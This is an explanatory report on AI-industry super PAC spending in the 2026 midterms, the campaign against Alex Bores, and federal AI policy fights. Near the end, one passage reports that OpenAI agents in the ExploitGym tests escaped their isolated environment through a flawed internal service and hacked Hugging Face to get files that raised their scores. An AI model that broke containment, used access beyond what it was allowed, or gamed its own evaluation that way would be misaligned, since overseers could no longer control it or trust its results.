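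Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. Even with this condition, the donation could free the group's other money for elections. For example, a nonprofit with $20 million might plan to spend half on issue advertisements and half on elections. If a company then gives it $10 million for issue advertisements only, the nonprofit can use the gift for those and spend its original $20 million on elections. This doubles its election spending without breaking the condition.

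The condition does stop the nonprofit from spending more on elections than it raises from everyone else. But that limit was unlikely to matter, because other donors had given Public First Action over $60 million by the end of June, and both AI networks together spent only $50.7 million in the primaries. There is no evidence that Public First Action moved money around in this way, and Anthropic may simply have wanted to pay for lobbying and public education. It is wrong to say either that Anthropic spent $40 million on the midterms or that its gifts couldn't have affected election spending.

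Amodei also gave the Public First network $1 million of his own.

The public knows less about who funds Public First than about who funds Leading the Future's super PACs. More than half of the nonprofit's money came from donors who can stay anonymous, even though the network wants AI companies to disclose more about their products. Some of those donors may work in the industry and fear retaliation, but voters can't check whether any of them have a financial stake in stricter rules. Leading the Future has the same problem with Build American AI.

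The Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that wants tougher AI regulation, focuses on the industry's spending. It published a map of AI money in congressional races and commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Guardrails Alliance wanted this result, and respondents were asked to consider AI super PAC support that few voters would learn about from an advertisement praising a candidate's record on drug prices. The finding would also apply to candidates supported by the Guardrails Alliance or Public First if voters regard those groups as AI super PACs too.

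### Counting the money once

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January through March, lists a $25 million donation from Andreessen Horowitz's management company. It also lists $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, but these entries, labeled "partnership attribution", divide the firm's gift between its two founders. The three entries add up to $50 million, but the committee reports total donations of $25 million for the quarter.

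Several published figures seem to contain this mistake. The Campaign Legal Center wrote in its May complaint that tech investors had spent over $125 million on the network. It listed $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. The firm and its founders had given $50 million in total, so the overall figure should have been about $75 million. The Guardrails Alliance (2026) put Leading the Future's fundraising at $125.5 million, $50 million more than the $75.54 million in receipts Transformer found in the filings through March. The Los Angeles Times linked $100 million to a venture capital firm, twice what Andreessen Horowitz gave.

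The error is hard to notice because Leading the Future had announced almost the same figure. According to NOTUS, the group said it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at year's end. The super PACs disclosed only about $51 million in donations for that period, and the lead committee had $39.3 million left. The rest of the $125 million could be undisclosed donations to nonprofits or pledges that donors had not yet paid.

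At least some of the roughly $125 million that the network claimed to have raised by the end of 2025 had probably been pledged but not yet received. By mid-April 2026, the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios, an increase of about $15 million. But Andreessen Horowitz alone had given $25 million in the meantime. If both claims are roughly accurate and cover the same groups, the earlier total already included about $10 million of that gift. The Tech Oversight Project raised this possibility when it asked whether the money was really new.

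Transfers within the network can also cause money to be counted twice. According to Transformer, the lead committee gave American Mission and Think Big $5 million each in December 2025 and again in February 2026. The lead committee made no independent expenditures of its own through early June. Adding these transfers to the affiliates' advertising spending would count up to $20 million twice. Citation Needed puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million, about $5 million more than the donations in the table above. Its fundraising figure for Think Big is $5.5 million, which probably combines Conway's $500,000 with one $5 million transfer from the lead committee.

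The safest method is to count money as a donation when it enters the network from outside and as spending when it leaves. For example, the lead committee started January with $39.3 million and by the end of March had received $25 million in donations and about $0.2 million in bank interest. Over the same period, it gave $10 million to its two affiliates, recorded $3 million as "other disbursements" and paid about $0.4 million in running costs, leaving $51.1 million. Only the $25 million was new money from donors, and the $10 million had not yet been spent on any advertisements.

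The same accounts cast doubt on NOTUS's report that Build American AI received $5 million from the lead committee in 2025. The committee paid out about $11 million that year, including $10 million to American Mission and Think Big. The nonprofit may have received the money later or from another source.

Two sources give the figure of $50.1 million for Leading the Future, but for different totals. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports it as the amount raised in 2025. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, reports it as the amount given by corporations. Public Citizen's figure equals Andreessen Horowitz's two gifts plus Perplexity's, while the 2025 total includes only one of Andreessen Horowitz's gifts, along with $25 million from the Brockmans.

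Totals for the whole industry depend even more on what they cover. The Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in donations to super PACs and dark money groups from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from people such as Sam Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. That total therefore includes money for both sides of the dispute over regulation. It also includes money that the groups may save or spend on something other than elections.

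Anthropic's $40 million, Amodei's $1 million and the $75 million that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future add up to $116 million. The remaining $64 million or more must come from other gifts or from double counting. Counting Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice, as the Center did in May, would explain most of the difference.

In June, The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) put the total for 17 political committees at more than $237 million. The Nation's figure of over $321 million for 14 super PACs is higher because it includes the crypto industry. Neither total measures how much money the opponents of AI regulation had.

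### The payments through Delaware companies

American Mission and Think Big send nearly all the money they spend to two companies registered in Delaware, which presumably pay whoever produces the advertisements. By late October 2026, American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny. The Campaign Legal Center's May 5 complaint is about hidden suppliers. The super PACs had named their donors, though news reports of "more than $30 million" routed through Delaware could give the impression that the network was hiding them.

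A super PAC must name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but it doesn't always have to name the subcontractors of a company it hires. In 1983, the FEC advised Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it could report its payments to a media company without listing the people that company paid. The FEC reasoned that the company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract independently and expected to have other clients.

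The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern don't meet these conditions. Both companies formed on October 30, 2025, and neither has a website. The Center found no clients for them outside the Leading the Future network. Yet American Mission and Think Big reported paying the two companies for services that usually come from different specialists, including television advertising, text messages and consulting. Lantern also received payments for polling and direct mail.

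The Center cites earlier cases in which the FEC acted. In one, a 1996 Senate candidate paid for automated phone calls through his media company because the company that made the calls had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting company to conceal payments to an Iowa state senator who supported her. In both cases, the intermediary only passed the money on. Summit Ridge and Lantern may be different, because they could be choosing and supervising the suppliers they pay.

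That distinction could decide the case, because three FEC commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss a similar complaint against another committee on the grounds that a committee has to name the final recipient only if the company in the middle is a mere conduit. The Center calls this a misreading of the law and has challenged the dismissal in court. Its evidence that Summit Ridge and Lantern are extensions of the super PACs is strong but circumstantial, since the Center has not identified who owns or works for either company.

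Bot Mutiny notes that Leading the Future has told Wired its tactics are legal. The FEC could obtain bank records and contracts to settle the question, but it can't open an investigation without enough commissioners. The practice also occurs outside the AI industry. The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes similar complaints against a super PAC that intervenes in Democratic primaries and against a Republican congressional candidate in Texas.

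Voters have a legitimate interest in the suppliers' names. A consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC supporting that candidate can pass the campaign's plans to the super PAC, whose spending is then no longer independent. Reporters and rival campaigns look for such overlaps in the filings, but they can't find them if every payment goes to Lantern or Summit Ridge.

The Center suggests the suppliers may have wanted to avoid publicity, either because opposing AI regulation is controversial or because the network supports both parties. Politicians press consultants to work for only one party, so a Democratic advertising firm might lose clients if its name appeared in the filings of a network that also backs Republicans.

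## The 2026 primaries and the campaign against Alex Bores

According to Sledge, the two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where state assemblyman Alex Bores was running. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary winner was very likely to take the seat. It was an odd race for a network with several major Trump donors to enter, but Bores had pushed an AI safety law through the state legislature.

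### The RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires large AI developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026). They must report incidents within 72 hours (Janssen, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, 2026). The safeguards must address "catastrophic" risks, which the Associated Press describes as those that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI system engineering a new virus (*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026).

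Bores sponsored the bill in the Assembly and entered the congressional race in October 2025. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November, before Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill. Hochul got legislators to agree to weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, which brought the law closer to California's, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future came to support the final version, and Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, has cited that support as proof that the network doesn't oppose all state AI laws. The network still opposed Bores, largely because he had wanted the stricter version.

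Bores had promised to write AI rules in Congress too, so a group that thought his first draft of the law was harmful had an ordinary reason to keep him out, even if supporting the law while trying to end his career looks like punishment.

### From a "patchwork" to deportations

Before the advertisements appeared, Bores told Politico (2026), "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI." He expected the attacks to avoid AI, even though it had prompted them, because polls showed broad support for AI safety rules.

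Bores was wrong about the first advertisement, which attacked his support for AI regulation. Think Big, Leading the Future's affiliate for Democratic races, ran it in December 2025, NOTUS reported. WYSU quotes an early Think Big advertisement, probably the same one, which warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". A viewer could accept this policy argument and still think that AI might cause a catastrophe.

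Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on an advertisement in December and $326,000 in January on one about Bores's earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), the January advertisement accused him of "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". A newspaper column, *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs*, describes anxious electronic music, images of paramilitaries in the street and the line "ICE is powered by Bores's tech".

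Until 2019, Bores led a team at Palantir that worked with the government, and his time there overlapped with the company's ICE contract. He says he never worked on that contract and kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he did work on. City & State established the overlap but not that Bores built anything ICE used. His campaign sent Think Big a letter calling the advertisement false and defamatory and demanding that it be taken down. Bores told KEYT that he had quit over the ICE contract, although the controversy about it began well before he left.

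Bores also accused his opponents of hypocrisy, since the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the affiliate for Republican races. In a statement to reporters, Vlasto also accused Bores of writing legislation "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters", while the network's advertisement to voters was about deportations.

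The ICE attack was not unique to AI politics. In a neighboring district, another committee attacked the Democrat Brad Lander for keeping New York City's money in "ICE-linked" investments, City & State reported. An attack about AI rules would also have addressed few voters' main concerns. AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

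The Palantir advertisement attacked Bores from the left, as too closely tied to President Trump's deportations. It gave voters no information about whether AI is dangerous or which party worries about it.

Bores's side came closer than the campaign against him to presenting AI regulation as a partisan issue. Advertisements supporting him said that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat, and Bores called his opponents "the very people funding Donald Trump". Democrats who heard this often enough might come to associate opposition to AI regulation with Trump and support for it with their own party. The description of the donors was largely accurate, but it left out their network's support for other Democrats. Nobody seems to have measured whether the advertisements for or against Bores changed what voters in the district thought about AI.

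### What each side spent

Think Big had already spent $1.1 million against Bores when Public First's Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race in February with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By June 10, Think Big had spent $6.46 million, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), and Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported $3.90 million in its own FEC filing. By primary day on June 23, Jobs and Democracy PAC had overtaken Think Big with a total of $15.03 million, according to Transformer, so about three-quarters of its money for Bores came in the last two weeks.

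A figure from early June is therefore far too low for the race as a whole. Later totals differ from one another because they cover different groups. You Can Push Back, the super PAC of Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, spent $3.3 million supporting Bores.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | Groups covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sledge | not separated | not separated | $21.3 million | The two networks |
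| Transformer | $15.0 million | $8.2 million | $23.2 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big |
| City & State | about $18 million | about $8 million | about $26 million | The two networks and Larsen's super PAC |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | AI super PACs in general |
| WYSU | not separated | not separated | over $29 million | AI and technology groups |

*AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) also reports about $15 million spent for Bores and $8.1 million against. Adding Larsen's $3.3 million to the $15 million produces City & State's $18 million. Two smaller committees, Dream NYC and the Guardrails Alliance, account for most of another $1 million. Dream NYC had spent $581,549 by June 4 and got most of its early money from an Anthropic employee, according to Transformer. Together, these groups spent about $27.4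 million, close to the $27.83 million that *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) reported on primary day.

The $1.9 million difference between Sledge's total and Transformer's is harder to explain, because both cover the same two networks. It may come from Jobs and Democracy PAC's filings. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists many identical purchases in the final days, including four digital advertising purchases of $294,142 each on June 15. Counting each repeated amount only once a day from June 15 to 17 would lower the committee's total by about $2.1 million. Sledge may have treated some of these entries as duplicates. But a committee can make several equal purchases on one day, so the similarity between $2.1 million and $1.9 million could be a coincidence.

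Bores said that his opponents had spent over $10 million, but that was the amount they had pledged. Filings show that they spent $8.16 million. Headlines about a war between OpenAI and Anthropic are also imprecise, since neither company bought these advertisements. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to AdImpact, a tracking firm cited in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

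### Lasher's victory

Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39.04% of the vote to Bores's 35.01%, with 94% of scanners reporting. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third with 10.79%, ahead of Nina Schwalbe with 7.09% and George Conway with 6.09%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting children, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). A week before the vote, Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had told the Associated Press that Lasher was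 "very good on AI issues too" and that Public First would win either way.

Leading the Future defeated its target but probably gained little in Congress. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher also had the support of Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Prediction markets already had him well ahead in March.

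Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's defeat.

The available polls are a poor test of this. In March, Public First's poll had Bores leading with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. A poll for Conway's campaign also put him at 11%, which makes the lower figure somewhat more believable. Bores then rose to 35%, but groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as Think Big spent against him. Voters may have been reacting to the attacks, to the supportive advertisements or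 to Bores himself.

The evidence that the attacks won him donors is better. Larsen told the Associated Press that he got involved in the race because OpenAI had threatened to "make examples of candidates" who want regulation. Public First also exists to counter Leading the Future. Without the attacks, Bores would probably have received much less outside support.

### Did other lawmakers hold back?

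The result of Bores's race does not by itself show whether the spending against him deterred other legislators. Even if he had won, it could have frightened those who had no hope of similar support. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), Bores wrote that the race would show every other politician "whether AI can be checked at all". Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, but that the winning side could use its victories to threaten other candidates.

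Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described the threat more narrowly to Rogelberg. He sees Leading the Future as warning politicians that it will target them if they lead a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First promises to support them if they do. His account fits this race, because both front-runners supported the RAISE Act but only its lead sponsor faced the attacks.

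A threat that affected only a few legislators could still stop a bill. Suppose 40 legislators would vote for an AI bill, but only five of them know enough to write one. If those five were frightened out of writing it, the bill would fail, even though the other 35 would truthfully say they had never felt any pressure.

No lawmaker seems to have said publicly that the spending made them drop a bill, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because few politicians would admit to it. Comparing AI bills and their sponsors in state legislatures before and after November 2025 would be more informative, though it would have to account for other pressures, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

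The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, but he kept speaking out on AI safety and criticized the AI super PACs during his campaign. He won his race for the state Senate on the same day Bores lost, and said he would continue to work on AI there. His case shows that a Republican could defy the administration on AI and still win. It is weaker evidence about the super PACs, because the pressure on him came from the White House and there is no sign that he faced anything like the $8 million campaign against Bores.

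Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them in Congress, as concern grew about the risks of powerful new models. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the campaign against Bores did not stop members of Congress from proposing and discussing AI bills.

Axios concluded that challenging the industry wasn't "proving politically toxic", which seems right for candidates in prominent races. A state legislator considering sponsoring a bill has more reason to worry, because Bores lost despite some $18 million in outside support. Kovacevich doubted there would be another battle like the one over Bores's race, so the next sponsor may have to face the attacks without similar support.

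### Contests inside each party

By July 9, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting for theirs, according to CNBC. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won. But as Kovacevich noted, AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat in Illinois, was the only one of Leading the Future's candidates to lose. Think Big spent $1.43 million supporting him, more than it spent supporting any other candidate, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). It spent $1.14 million on another Illinois Democrat, Melissa Bean, who won. In Florida it spent $309,574 supporting Representative Jared Moskowitz, also a Democrat.

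Public First's largest commitment after Bores was to Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who won her primary. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.62 million supporting her, nearly all of it within five days in February, according to Transformer's dated spending record.

Both networks also spent in Republican primaries in Texas. Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, American Mission, supported Chris Gober with an advertisement that called him a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune reported that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, only his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. Public First's Republican affiliate, Defending Our Values PAC, spent nearly $480,000 in February on Carlos De La Cruz, who also won.

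The candidates in each primary belonged to the same party, so voters could not use party to infer where they stood on AI. Candidates competed to look like better Democrats or better Republicans, which explains why the same network could present Gober as a loyal Trump supporter and attack Bores for helping Trump's deportations.

Republicans in Utah also argued among themselves about data centers. Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator, unsuccessfully challenged Representative Blake Moore over the proposed Stratos data center, which had become contentious because of its size and water demand. Moore did not oppose the project outright, saying that data centers mattered for national security and that local communities should have a say in how their water was managed.

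## What party leaders said and did about AI, 2025 to October 2026

Voters choosing between two candidates from the same party could not use party labels to tell which one was worried about AI. National politicians, however, had been taking positions on AI since 2025, at first arguing mostly about which level of government should make the rules. By September 2026, President Trump was publicly calling warnings of an AI takeover a hoax.

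### The 99 to 1 vote

In June 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was trying to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's main budget bill. States that kept enforcing such laws would lose federal money for expanding broadband. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the language held $42 billion hostage. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that half a billion dollars was at stake under a later version. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported the moratorium. Microsoft and Meta treated it as a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

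The opposition also came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which promotes Cantwell's role, counts 17 Republican governors among the opponents, more than half of the party's governors. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also objected. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* describes how Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1 on July 1.

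The vote total overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once the compromise had failed, senators who liked the idea probably saw little point in defending it.

The vote is also weak evidence of what senators thought about AI's dangers. Cantwell wanted states to be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians and children. She would accept preemption if federal rules came first, but said states must be free to act until Congress passed them. A senator could agree with either of them without a view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Leading the Future launched almost two months after the vote, so its money can't explain how anyone voted.

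### Trump's order and the state laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" laws and make the states that had them ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. The Senate had rejected a similar funding threat five months earlier.

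The order also told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. The child safety exemption met one of Blackburn's objections. Besides the usual arguments about a patchwork of rules and foreign rivals, the order claimed that state laws were forcing "ideological bias" into AI models, citing Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. That claim gave Republicans a partisan reason to dislike state regulation, but not to doubt catastrophic risks, which the order did not discuss.

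The resulting proposals came out on March 20, 2026. They contained 27 recommendations over four pages, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The main one was that Congress should override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The recommendations were not binding, and Congress had to work out how to turn them into law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes.

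California, New York and Illinois, all governed by Democrats, had passed safety laws for the most advanced models. Some Republican state politicians also wanted to regulate AI. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who opposes federal preemption, pushed for an AI "bill of rights" with safeguards on the industry, but it failed. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House opposed, complained of "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*. The difference between Democratic and Republican states therefore partly reflects pressure from a Republican president on his own party.

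### Bills in Congress

Some of these disagreements reached Congress, where most of the main proposals had sponsors from both parties. The table lists the proposals that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026) describe in the most detail.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Stage by mid-September 2026 |
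| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn (R) | Require audits of high-risk systems for political bias, and override only state laws that conflict with it | Draft, March |
| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Set national rules and override state laws on AI development for three years | Draft, June; since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits, and let the commerce secretary halt development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July |
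| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down | Introduced in July |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Announced on September 3 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced on September 9 |

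Obernolte, a Republican, wants the government to be able to halt AI development, so he has accepted that AI could be catastrophic, or at least that the possibility deserves a law. He may be unusual among House Republicans because he is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, but Moran and Lawler also put their names to bills about losing control of AI systems.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The Republican majority leader, John Thune, was working with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to revive an AI safety bill. Thune said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) contrasted this remark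 with Trump's position.

Democrats also disagreed with one another. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said her draft with Obernolte would replace the California, New York and Illinois safety laws with federal rules. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was therefore proposing to override New York's RAISE Act in the same month that its lead sponsor, Alex Bores, lost his primary. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, wanted Congress to pass Obernolte's legislation, and named cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended goals among his priorities. Other Democrats received industry help through Leading the Future's network, which had spent over $10 million supporting members of the party.

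Politico reported that many Democrats rejected federal safeguards weaker than the states' own and preferred to wait to see whether they would win back Congress in November. Waiting made sense for a party that expected more bargaining power in a few months, but it also meant that a Democrat who took AI risk seriously might vote against a safety bill or refuse to negotiate one.

### An intrusion and a call to slow down

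On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It asked developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration evidently thought some models could be dangerous enough to inspect, but it let companies decide whether to provide access.

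Trump had been due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks, whose term as a special White House adviser had expired in March, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). If the report is right, people in the industry weakened a federal policy by calling the president. Such access, which doesn't appear in any filing, may matter more than super PAC spending.

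In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have files connected with the exercises, hacked the company and took information that raised their scores, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* (2026).

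After the hack, politicians could cite a real event instead of a forecast, and Gottheimer and Lawler cited it as a reason for their bill. But the hack can't explain all of the activity in Congress, because Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft, which included safety tests and audits, a month earlier.

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On September 12 Amodei wrote in an essay, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of ..." He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and checks on progress, and that governments try to coordinate internationally. He said Anthropic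 would adopt the first proposal on its own.

Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government for help with international coordination. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, also supported a slowdown. Musk, who had taken Sacks's side in the October 2025 quarrel over Anthropic, wrote, "Dario is right." His agreement meant Republicans could no longer attribute the warnings only to a company they associated with Democrats.

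### The president's answer

Trump's first response was fairly mild. In Ireland on September 13, he told reporters that "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were raising the subject when they shouldn't, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. He also called it a "HOAX" that AI would take over the world, destroy humanity and do "all other things bad", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*.

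Read literally, that last phrase means AI poses no danger at all, but Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. These claims make sense only if an AI company can do harm. Taken together, his statements seem to mean that AI will not take over the world, and that existing law and his own judgment can handle its other dangers.

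*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and put fear of AI on the same list as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. This is a much stronger party cue than the December order. A Republican who knows nothing about AI but already believes the other items are hoaxes can infer what to think about this one. The accusation was odd because Trump was answering the heads of AI companies, though Democrats had criticized him. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, responded to Amodei's essay by accusing Trump of having "nodded off" while the country drove in the dark, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

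Other Republican leaders did not go as far as Trump. Vance said that Americans shouldn't be "scared of anything", but also that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and warned that hasty regulation would make the US lose the race to China. He wanted AI companies to take the lead in making AI safer, implying that he accepted that safety was a problem. Cruz did not comment publicly on Trump's posts. He had earlier supported "rules and guardrails" but thought that slowing AI down was impossible.

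Senator Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, described AI's benefits but warned that it could cause catastrophic damage without safeguards. She asked Cruz to hold a hearing with the companies' executives. Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called the executives' agreement "a start" and said the country should ban superintelligence altogether.

### The "doomer" charge after the industry's warning

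In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. That accusation became harder to defend once several of those competitors were also asking for a slower pace. Critics of the warnings continued to question the motives behind them, but suggested different ones.

Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging for regulation, which reminded him of a Trojan horse. This was the bootlegger argument again, now applied to the whole industry. It has some force, because a slowdown that everyone observes would let each company ease off without falling behind. Trump, however, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His question weakens Vance's suspicion, because leaders can't be asking out of greed for rules that would ruin their companies.

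Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He conceded that he couldn't see what they saw in their laboratories. He also wrote that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This is a reasonable point about incentives, but it assumes that AI could enable one kind of disaster, and in 2025 Sacks had dismissed predictions of AI disaster as mistaken. His advice also didn't address Amodei's proposal for common standards, which was meant to solve the problem that a company slowing down alone could lose to its rivals.

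Sacks and his co-hosts also suggested on their podcast that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected to the election and to the threat from open-source AI. The July hack is a simpler explanation for at least part of the alarm.

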